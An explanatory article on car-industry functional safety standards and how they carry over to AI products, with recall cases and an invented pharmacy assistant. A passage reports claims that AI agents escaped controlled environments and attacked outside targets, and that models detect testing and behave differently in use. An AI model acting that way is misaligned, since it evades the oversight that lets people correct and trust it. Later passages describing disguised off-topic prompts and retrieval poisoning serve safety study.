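# Automotive Safety Engineering Applied to Software and AI Products

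## How car makers design for failure, and why AI developers borrow from them

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with what a machine does when its electrical, electronic or software parts go wrong. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard on the subject, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Before a car goes on sale, its maker uses functional safety methods to find out how the car could hurt someone and decide what it should do when something fails. Developers of AI products have a similar problem because they sell software to the public knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. They need to adapt the car makers' methods, though, because a trained model can give a wrong output even when nothing in it has broken.

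### The basic terms

In electric power steering, for example, a sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, a control unit calculates how much help to give, and a motor adds torque (twisting force) to the driver's own. The steering column still joins the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the driver can steer without the motor, but with more effort. Becker, Brewer and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, analyzed a generic system of this kind for the US Department of Transportation and found four ways it could endanger a car. The car may move sideways when nobody has steered it, or move sideways less than the driver wants. The power assistance may cut out suddenly. In cars whose rear wheels also steer, those wheels may sit at the wrong angle and drag.

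In 2025, BMW recalled 36,922 X3s in the United States, all with the same software, because an undetected sensor fault could let the steering wheel move by itself. The steering torque sensor has two channels, and the diagnostic software could miss a malfunction in one of them if it happened while the car stood still. BMW told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it knew of about 21 possibly related cases and no accidents or injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V857* (2025).

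Engineers split such an event into stages. The *fault* is the initial abnormal condition, here the bad sensor channel. It produces an *error*, a reading that no longer matches the real torque on the wheel. If nothing catches the error, the result is a *failure*, meaning the steering stops doing what its designers intended. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car whose wheel turns without a command. The harm itself is the injury to a driver or pedestrian. BMW knew of no harm when it recalled its cars over the hazard. *Risk* combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be, so the same unintended movement of the steering wheel carries far more risk on a motorway than in a parked car.

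A *safe state* is a mode of operation in which a failed system poses no unreasonable risk. The system can be operating normally, operating at a reduced level or switched off. For power steering, Becker and colleagues give three examples: assisting only at low speeds, straightening the rear wheels and no longer steering them, or switching off all assistance so that the driver steers through the mechanical linkage alone. In each case the car also notifies the driver.

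Switching off can itself be risky, as Honda found with the 2025 Acura RDX. A supplier had entered one wrong value in the steering software. If the driver steered sharply in a turn, with the car in Comfort mode and lane keeping active, a signal could cross a safety threshold and the software would register a fault that did not exist. It then responded as designed for a real fault, lighting the warning indicators and cutting the power assistance, which made the steering heavier in the middle of the turn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V582* (2025) lists 17,330 potentially affected cars, 84 warranty claims and no reported injuries.

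### The family of standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published IEC 61508, the oldest of the standards behind this work, in 1998. The current edition is IEC (2010). The standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. It is meant to give each industry a basis for its own standard and to serve developers in industries that have none.

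Car makers took the first route. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, adding its own scale for ranking hazards (the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D) and rules for dealings between customers and suppliers. Those rules matter because faults can come from suppliers. Bosch supplied the steering software in the BMW recall, and the wrong value in the Acura came from a supplier two steps down the chain. A company that builds a product on another company's AI model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

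The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011), applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), also covered trucks, buses and motorcycles, and added guidance on semiconductors and on failures that depend on one another. Both editions deal with malfunctions and do not cover how well a system performs when working normally.

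In a slide presentation on ISO 26262, the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, objected that safety is different from reliability, because a system can be unsafe even when none of its components fails if the function itself is unsafe. For example, a lane-keeping system might mistake a line of fresh tar for a lane marking. The camera, processor and software all work as built, but the car still steers the wrong way. Engineers call this a *functional insufficiency*.

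ISO 21448 fills that gap. It appeared as a preliminary specification in January 2019 and as a full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), in June 2022. It is meant for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings correctly, such as emergency braking and automated driving. It does not cover faults, which fall under ISO 26262, or cyberattacks. It also excludes airbags and stability control because engineers already have trusted ways of testing them.

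Neither standard covers trained models in detail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both to AI components in vehicles. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, guidance on training data, and a life cycle that continues after release, but leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance and does not need information about the road. It states that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that its AI components are safe.

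Committees did much to carry these methods over to AI. One ISO subcommittee on vehicle electronics, TC 22/SC 32, is responsible for all three car standards and has a working group on safety and artificial intelligence. A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, supplied much of the terminology. A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. Nancy Leveson has also had a visible influence. Becker and colleagues applied her hazard analysis method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to steering, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked example of it. The method covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts, which makes it a natural candidate for software.

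All four documents were due for change in late 2026:

- **IEC 61508.** Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), clarifies how AI fits into the scope but adds little in the way of requirements for it, and mostly points to outside guidance. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.
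- **ISO 26262.** A third edition is under way, at different speeds for different parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft when comments closed in March.
- **ISO 21448.** ISO began a study of a working draft for the second edition on 3 July 2026.
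- **ISO/PAS 8800.** ISO lists it as due for revision. The committee dropped a proposed companion, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March 2026. Two technical reports began in June instead: DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### The order of work

The order matters because each step uses the result of the one before, and an engineer who started by choosing fault checks would not know which ones mattered. Becker and colleagues first wrote down what the steering system does and where its boundaries lie. They then used two methods separately to look for hazards, in case one found something the other missed. They ranked each hazard and gave it a safety goal, the top-level requirement that the design must meet. After that, they traced what could cause each hazard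 and decided how the system should detect faults, tell the driver and reach a safe state.

The comparison with AI uses an invented example, a pharmacy assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers patients' questions about medicines and changes their prescription refills. Any figures given for it are illustrative.

| Step | Electric power steering | Pharmacy assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
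| Limits of use | Vehicle type, speeds, driving situations | Adult patients of one pharmacy chain; no emergencies |
| Hazards | Sideways movement without a steering command | Wrong dose in an answer; refill of a drug that the doctor has stopped |
| Targets | A safety goal for each hazard, with a rank from A to D | A highest acceptable rate for each kind of harmful answer |
| Checks | Comparison of the two sensor channels | Comparison of each refill change with the prescription record |
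| Warnings | Dashboard light and message | Request to the patient to confirm; alert to a pharmacist |
| Safe state | Assistance off, mechanical steering remains | No refill changes; a pharmacist takes over |
| Release | A safety case: a structured argument with evidence | The same, for one version of the model |
| Monitoring in service | Warranty claims, field reports, recalls | Pharmacists' corrections, complaints, fresh tests after each update |

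In practice, problems found later send engineers back to earlier work. The steering wheel of a BMW on the assembly line moved unexpectedly on 22 August 2025. An engineering review began on 1 September, cases from the field followed through the autumn, and BMW decided on a recall on 4 December, fifteen weeks after the first sign. Honda took longer over the Acura, about ten months from the first complaint to the decision. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for the same process with AI. The developer collects data from the field, judges the risk and, if necessary, retrains the model, tests and approves it again, and puts it back into service.

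### Why cars, and the case for aviation or nuclear power

AI developers borrow from car makers partly because both design for users with little or no training. Airlines and power stations employ trained operators and can retrain them when the equipment changes. A driver passes one test, often decades before buying a car with many functions that no instructor explained, and people who type questions into an AI pharmacy assistant have had no training in it. Car standards allow for drivers' limited training. ISO 26262 ranks a hazard partly by whether an ordinary driver could still prevent the harm, and ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee.

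Car makers' scale and software updates also attract AI developers. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in the United States in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. Manufacturers fixed recalls covering about 4.4 million vehicles wholly or partly with over-the-air software updates, as BMW did with the X3. So the industry has experience changing safety-related software in products that customers already own, which AI companies do all the time.

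The same figures can also be used to argue against cars. A recall means that a fault has already reached customers, and owners do not always respond. The average completion rate for recalls begun in 2024 was 73.4 per cent. An industry that corrects itself through recalls needs its failures to be small enough to learn from.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, thinks that frontier AI has passed that point. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that the leading AI laboratories should work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). Robinson had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Robinson, who had also led transparency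 work on the company's safety team, wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but he thinks that period is over (Newtalk, *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護*, 2026).

His evidence was a series of incidents since early summer in which AI agents escaped controlled environments and attacked outside targets. Such mistakes were typical, he wrote, given "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He wanted safeguards that would keep an inevitable human error from leading to disaster. He added that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and may behave differently once in use. If so, good test results before release are weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a steering motor.

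Robinson's comparison seems better for a laboratory that trains very capable models. There are few such laboratories, expert staff run them, and a single failure could be too large to learn from afterwards. The pharmacy assistant is much more like a car. It has a great many users, none of them trained, and a typical error would injure one patient, though an error in an update could reach every user at once.

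The two approaches also have more in common than the argument suggests. The nuclear industry's standard for plant control systems, IEC 61513 (third edition, IEC 2026), and ISO 26262 both derive from IEC 61508. Redundancy is also common in cars. The BMW's torque sensor had two channels, but the software that should have detected a failure in one of them let the fault through.

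## Identify the kind of failure: broken parts, design faults and model errors

BMW's steering recall involved two kinds of failure. A sensor channel could break in any one car at an unpredictable time, while the diagnostic software had the same flaw in every car. Better sensors would have broken less often but left the software flaw in place. Engineers therefore identify the kind of failure before choosing a remedy. Adding a backup, for example, helps when a part breaks but not when software is faulty, because a second copy of the software has the same fault.

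A product that contains a trained model can fail in four ways: random hardware failure, systematic software failure, functional insufficiency and model error.

### Random hardware failure

A random hardware failure occurs when a part breaks at an unpredictable time but at a measurable average rate. Over a part's life, this rate follows a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high because parts with manufacturing defects fail early, stays low and flat for years, then climbs as the remaining parts wear out. Manufacturers test new parts to remove those that would fail early and replace old ones before they wear out, so most calculations concern the flat period. During this period, the failure rate λ is constant, and the probability that a part survives for a time t is e^(−λt). A part in this period that has worked for five years is therefore no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one.

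Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fails on average once in ten million hours and that a car runs for 8,000 hours in its life. Each car then has a 0.08 per cent chance of a sensor failure. Nobody can predict which cars will have one, but a company that sells a million cars can expect about 800 failures.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of typical sensor failures from ISO 26262. A reading may go out of range, shift by some amount, oscillate, or stick at a plausible value. A stuck reading can be hard to notice because each value looks normal by itself.

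Radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a bit in the memory that holds an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) treat a random change to a neural network's connection during use as a conventional fault in the system that runs the network. Conventional remedies such as error-correcting memory therefore apply.

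### Systematic software failure

A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, and only changing the design removes it. The wrong value in the Acura's steering software is an example, since every affected car had it from the start.

The software around an AI model can fail in the same way. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated vehicle whose planning software lacked numerical precision. A calculation produced "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, and this ended up in the speed limit field. The vehicle then accelerated out of control, which even a perfect model would not have prevented. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) lists similar faults in AI-driven robots, including crashes when a model's output does not match the input the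 next component requires.

Systematic failures also have an average frequency, which depends on how often the conditions that trigger them occur. This frequency varies so much between faults that the number of bugs is a poor measure of how often software will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults found were of a kind that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

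### Functional insufficiency

In a functional insufficiency, the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method based on ISO 21448, distinguishes insufficient specifications from insufficient performance, such as an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles. The insufficiency does no harm until a particular combination of circumstances, called a *triggering condition*, produces a hazardous output. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the triggering condition was a line of fresh tar.

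Self-driving cars are an example of an insufficient specification. Their designers made them stop when they cannot resolve an uncertainty, which is often sensible. But stopped cars have blocked roads, sometimes for hours, and kept out emergency vehicles, as Missy Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA adviser, describes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The cars did what their designers intended, but the design was inadequate when a fire engine needed to use the street.

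*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a comparable example with a language model. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No individual component seems to have failed. The pharmacy assistant could do the same if it read last night's copy of the prescription records and refilled a drug that the doctor had stopped this morning.

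### Model error

A model error is a wrong output from a trained model in which nothing has broken. It overlaps with functional insufficiency, since a model that makes too many errors for its task is insufficient. The terms are still worth separating because a self-driving car's stopping rule can be inadequate without any model error, and another component can catch a model error before it causes harm.

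In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise attributed the crash to a model that had estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, the lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data.

Pan and colleagues give two examples of language model failures. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited works that do not exist and included an invented court quotation.

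Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe two weaknesses behind such errors. A model may generalise badly, reacting unpredictably to situations unlike its training data, or it may lack robustness, treating similar inputs inconsistently. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces bad generalisation to the specification. For example, a developer specifies the training data incompletely, so it lacks some kind of animal. When one of those animals walks onto a road, which is the triggering condition, the model misses it and the car may hit it.

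Developers of language software sometimes use "systematic" and "random" differently from hardware engineers. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), systematic errors share a cause, such as a medical term missing from a dictionary, while random errors are one-offs, such as new misspellings. Hallucinations, a language model's fabrications, fit neither category. None of these errors is random in the hardware engineer's sense, because no part has broken.

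### Why "deterministic" and "probabilistic" are misleading

For many systems, mechanical failure is closer to probabilistic and model error closer to deterministic, though people often say the reverse. Parts break at random times, and engineers can state only the average rate. A frozen neural network, one that has stopped learning, computes a fixed function, so if it misreads an image today, it will misread the identical image tomorrow.

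It still makes sense to speak of the probability that such a network will be wrong, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines a model's failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the share of inputs the model would get wrong over an endless run.

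Suppose that the pharmacy assistant, with sampling switched off, gives a wrong dose in only two situations: when the patient uses a discontinued brand name, and when the question mixes up milligrams and millilitres. If one question in 1,000 is of the first type and one in 2,500 of the second, the failure probability is 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014, or 14 wrong answers in 10,000. In a branch with many elderly customers, old brand names might turn up in one question in 200. The failure probability there is 0.0054, almost four times as high, though the model is the same. (These figures are illustrative too.)

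Zhao uses the same sum for the failure of a safety function and concludes that reliability is a property of a model together with its users. The distribution p(x) is called the *operational profile*. The operational design domain sets out the conditions under which a product is meant to work, and the profile adds how often each occurs. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), applied the idea to image classifiers and assumed that the test images represented the profile. A developer who tests on a different mix of questions from the one customers ask can measure an error rate precisely and still be wrong about the rate customers will experience.

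The sum also counts all wrong answers equally. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that software can be safe despite failing often, and can do catastrophic harm even if it rarely fails. To assess safety, the pharmacy's developer would calculate a separate sum for each kind of harmful answer, so that a tenfold overdose does not count the same as a misspelled name.

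Language models usually add randomness of their own. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The same question may therefore get the right dose in one conversation and the wrong dose in the next. Pai's formula can cover this if e(x) is redefined as the share of runs, from 0 to 1, in which the model gets x wrong. A developer can remove most of this randomness by always choosing the most likely token. But if the resulting answer to a question is wrong, every patient who asks it in the same words will get that wrong answer.

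In a conversation, the input includes what the patient wrote earlier, so there are far more possible inputs than questions. Zhao adds that human or AI judges may misjudge the answers and that successive results may depend on one another. If the results are dependent, 2,000 of them can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### The dispute over failure probabilities

In a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argues that methods designed for random hardware failures do not suit AI. One such method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers go through a system's parts and work out how each could fail and what would follow. Another is the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident. Khlaaf says that these methods rely on knowing what each part should do and how often it breaks. Software failures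 come from design flaws, so treating them as random is infeasible and diverts attention from those flaws. FMEA also concentrates on individual parts and can miss failures caused by interactions between them.

She thinks trained models make matters worse. Developers of ordinary software can gain confidence in it through rigorous design and checking. A model's design, however, determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She recommends assessing the whole system instead, within a stated operational design domain.

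Pai agrees that a frozen model's errors are systematic but thinks engineers can still assign them a probability. He considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Aviation practice normally sets numerical failure targets for hardware but requires a rigorous development process for software. Pai instead puts the sign detector's errors in a fault tree alongside random hardware failures and uses the tree to calculate how often the detector can be allowed to miss a sign.

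Pai explicitly assumes that the camera works, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and that nothing else in the scene looks like a "No Entry" sign. He also assumes that the mix of inputs stays stable, since the failure probability would otherwise change. The most doubtful assumption is that the detector's results on successive images are independent. If glare hides the sign in one frame of a video, it probably hides it in the next. If the detector has a 10 per cent chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance of two misses in a row is 1 per cent when the errors are independent, but 10 per cent when they are perfectly linked. Pai concedes that real video breaks this assumption. He uses it only to set the requirements and says that engineers must test the detector on realistic, linked images.

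Khlaaf is right that a failure probability does not reveal a cause. The pharmacy's developer could not learn from a figure of 14 wrong doses in 10,000 that old brand names were to blame. She is also right that examining a list of parts is a poor way to find failures like the outdated maintenance procedure, and that a model meant for every conceivable purpose has no definable operational profile. However, she overgeneralises when she describes the behaviour of machine learning models as non-deterministic, because a frozen classifier can be deterministic. Her own method also needs frequencies, because it ranks each hazard by severity and likelihood. In one example, she rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", with a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10. She leaves how to determine such likelihoods to future research.

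Pai's approach fills part of that gap for narrow tasks. A sign detector has one job, a clear definition of error and inputs that engineers can sample. Refill changes in the pharmacy assistant are similar because each request has a right outcome that a pharmacist can check against the record. Open conversation about medicines is closer to the systems that worry Khlaaf. The developer could estimate an error rate for it, but should trust the figure less and spend more effort looking for causes.

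Other researchers keep the older methods but change what they cover. Salay and colleagues found that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as a bad training set, but that these faults all lead to the same kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. Since most software fails that way too, they saw no need for a different failure analysis. Pan and colleagues keep FMEA but extend it to the model's reasoning, memory and use of tools, and to the people and other AI systems around it. They use incident reports to learn about causes, but don't calculate rates from them without a record of how much the system was used, because ten reported errors could come from a thousand conversations or ten million.

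### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the matter

The AI standard for road vehicles accommodates both views. Its scope covers three sources of risk: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Developers adapt the relevant clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. According to the standard's introduction, they address functional insufficiencies, which include most dangerous model errors, by extending the methods of ISO 21448 and using a causal model to find the source. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly separates two chains of causes, one in which certain inputs expose an insufficiency in the model and another in which a hardware or software fault disrupts the platform that runs it.

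Skoglund and colleagues apply the standard to a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a battery fire. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, but a conventional program that prepares the model's input remains under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the same AI system.

The standard does not specify how low an error rate must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that developers who use the standard must already have converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand back control in others. The paper also finds that statistical methods work mostly the same way whether or not a component uses machine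 learning, which supports Pai.

### Practical differences

| | Broken part | Model error | Consequence for the pharmacy assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | A worn part may become loose, noisy or slow | The model does not wear, so the first sign may be a wrong answer | Pharmacists check a regular sample of answers |
| Visible sign | Often a lost signal or impossible reading | A wrong answer can look just like a right one | Software compares doses with the prescription record |
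| Spread | Cars fail one at a time | Every copy has the same flaw | The developer must be able to disable a function for everyone |
| Changed inputs | The part tolerates variation within its rated limits | New wording or lighting can change the output | Testers ask each question in many ways |
| Provocation | Tampering usually requires access to the car | Users can search for inputs that cause errors, and share them | Testers try to obtain refills they should not get |
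| Repair | A new part restores the known failure rate | Retraining may fix one error and create others | The developer repeats the full tests after each update |

Some of these contrasts are not sharp. Electronic parts on the flat stretch of the bathtub curve also often fail without warning, and conventional software has the same flaw in every copy, as the Acura recall showed. Something like wear can also occur in a model, because an unchanged model may make more errors when conditions change. This could happen when a fleet of robotaxis moves to a city with different buses, or when new drugs come on the market for a pharmacy model to handle.

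Model errors can also be hard to explain afterwards. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked for no obvious reason. Other manufacturers' cars had the same problem, and its cause was still unknown when Cummings wrote her article in IEEE Spectrum. She also noted that a car may behave differently on the same road as the sun moves, just as a language model's reply can change with the order of the words in a prompt. In medical software, errors that appear or disappear when the wording changes suggest that the system is responding more to the form of the question than to its clinical content, according to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*.

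A low error rate among ordinary patients is no evidence that the assistant is secure against people who provoke errors deliberately. Pai's sum for the failure probability weights each input by how often it arrives in normal use, but someone who wants an unauthorised refill will look for the rare inputs that work and repeat them. An error that ordinary patients would trigger once in a million questions could then occur every day. Attackers can also cause errors without talking to the assistant. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false material in the documents that an AI system retrieves.

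Retraining is a less predictable repair than replacing a part. Salay and colleagues warn that training can give a different result even on the same data, and that a slightly different training set can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. This makes it hard to reuse earlier safety evidence. Pan and colleagues treat each retraining as a repair that requires new evidence, and apply the same rule to changes in the documents and tools a model uses. The pharmacy would have to retest its assistant after updating the drug database, even if the model had not changed.

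## Set the limits of use and rank the hazards

A developer can judge how dangerous a failure is only for a stated use. Someone who uses a wrong drug dose to answer a quiz question loses a point, but a patient who is given that dose could die. Car makers therefore set the limits of use before they rank hazards. The rank determines how much work they must put into preventing each hazard.

### Operational design domains in cars and AI products

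An automated car's operational design domain is the set of road types, weather and speeds its maker designed it for. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in heavy rain, so approval for one set of conditions is weak evidence that the car is safe in another.

Khlaaf wants such limits for other AI products too. She compares these products to aircraft, which regulators certify one design at a time, and she thinks it is unproductive to start by assessing a language model for every conceivable task. Road layouts and weather don't help much in describing a chatbot's work, so she proposes five categories of her own.

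| Khlaaf's category | What it covers | Pharmacy assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health: medicines and refills |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system uses, data labellers, human supervisors | Adult patients of one chain; its pharmacists |
| Vector | The part through which harm can enter, such as a sensor, training data or an interface | The chat window; the link to the prescription record |
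| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Elderly patients; patients who write in a second language |
| Assets | Data, money, staff and equipment that need protection | Prescription records |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and ask what hazards each could produce. In one of Khlaaf's examples, which combines human health, end users, training data and race, a skin cancer classifier may mistake a cancer for something benign because its training data do not properly represent darker skin. She also wants developers to specify any human supervisor's role, because a vague role hides risks. "A pharmacist checks the answers" would be too vague unless the developer also stated which answers, how soon, and whether the pharmacist could change them.

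Only the first two categories set limits in the car maker's sense. The others are mainly a checklist of how harm can occur and whom or what it can affect. The list of protected characteristics might help a developer notice that the assistant works badly for patients with poor English, but a pharmacy could not reasonably exclude those patients in response. The developer still has to write the limits, such as the pharmacy assistant's exclusion of emergencies.

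### What narrowing a product gains and costs

Such limits are hard to set for general-purpose models because these models have so many uses. The same risk can also have different causes and consequences in each use, so Khlaaf asks for a separate assessment of every intended use.

Limits of use are also harder to enforce in a chat product than in an automated car, which can check its map and sensors before it takes over the driving. A chat window accepts any text, so the developer can define the model's task but must then rely on the model or a separate filter to detect questions outside it.

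Narrowing the product to one task makes the list of hazards short enough to analyse. It can also keep a company within the rules of a regulated profession. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about setting up a clinical research platform. If a user asks it which treatment to choose, even a medically correct reply could breach regulations or professional norms.

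In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models stay within such limits. They gave each model written instructions that turned it into one of 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler. Each assistant received 50 valid questions in English and 3,351 off-topic general-knowledge questions. They also used a language model to reword the off-topic questions to look like part of the assistant's job. In some tests, they added a reminder after the user's question to return to the original instructions.

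| Model | Valid questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) with reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reminder | 56.6% | 100% | 93.8% |

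The reminder worked very well for Llama, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than four in ten valid questions. Before adopting it, a developer would have to measure how often the model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer. One lapse also made others more likely. When Llama was acting as a personnel assistant, its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69 to 3 per cent after it had answered one. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but any filter involves a trade-off between the two errors.

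A filter of this kind may also wrongly refuse some groups of users more often than others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes such a filter, lists this among the risks and recommends setting the threshold on representative traffic and combining the filter with other safeguards, including human review where the stakes are high.

For the pharmacy, the most worrying off-topic question is an emergency that a patient unintentionally presents as a routine request. A patient might write, "My chest has felt tight since I started the new tablets, can I have my refill early?" If the assistant simply processes the refill, it misses the emergency, and a stock reply that it can only help with prescriptions would be little better. The developer therefore has to treat emergencies as a hazard even though the limits of use exclude them.

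### How car makers rank a hazard

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the procedure in Part 3 of ISO 26262 for listing and ranking hazardous events. It begins with the *item*, the system under study. Suppose the item is an electric car's accelerator system, which consists of the pedal, its sensor, a control unit and the motor. Engineers write down its functions and boundaries. They assess it without its internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains, because the purpose is to find out how much protection it needs.

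Next, engineers list possible malfunctions, often by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "wrong direction" to each function. For example, applying "more" to torque delivery means the motor delivers more torque than the driver requested. They look for the causes later, using methods such as fault trees, FMEA and Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis.

The danger of too much torque depends on the driving situation, so the engineers combine each malfunction with different situations. One situation is heavy traffic at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour, on a good road with good visibility. Too much torque in this situation is a *hazardous event*, in which the car surges forward and hits the vehicle in front. The engineers then give the event three ratings.

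| Rating | Severity (S): the likely injury | Exposure (E): how often drivers meet the situation | Controllability (C): whether people can still avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year for most drivers | Simple |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | Normally possible |
| 3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal | Once a month or more for an average driver | Difficult or impossible |
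| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive | (not used) |

A crash at this speed can kill, so severity is S3. Fast driving in heavy traffic is common, so exposure is E4. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) bases controllability on an average driver who has normal training and is fit to drive. Such a driver would brake but might well not stop the car in time, so controllability is C3.

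The standard gives the resulting rank, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), in a table of 36 combinations. The table follows the sum of the three numbers:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

A sum of 6 or less needs only ordinary quality management (QM), and half of the 36 combinations fall in this range. The surging car scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and gets ASIL D, which no other combination reaches. Each scale also has a zero, for example for an event that injures nobody, and the table excludes any event with a zero.

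Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes the three scales as logarithmic, meaning that each step stands for a multiple of the one before. Adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them, so adding the ratings roughly multiplies the likelihood of harm by its severity. Krisper objects that the ratings only give an order, like places in a race, and that arithmetic on them has no firm meaning.

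The engineers rank each hazard in other situations too and keep the worst rank. If the same car lurches forward from a standstill, for example, the impact is slower and the rank may be only B. They then write a safety goal for each hazard and give it that hazard's worst rank. Here the goal would be to prevent unintended acceleration above a stated strength for longer than a stated time.

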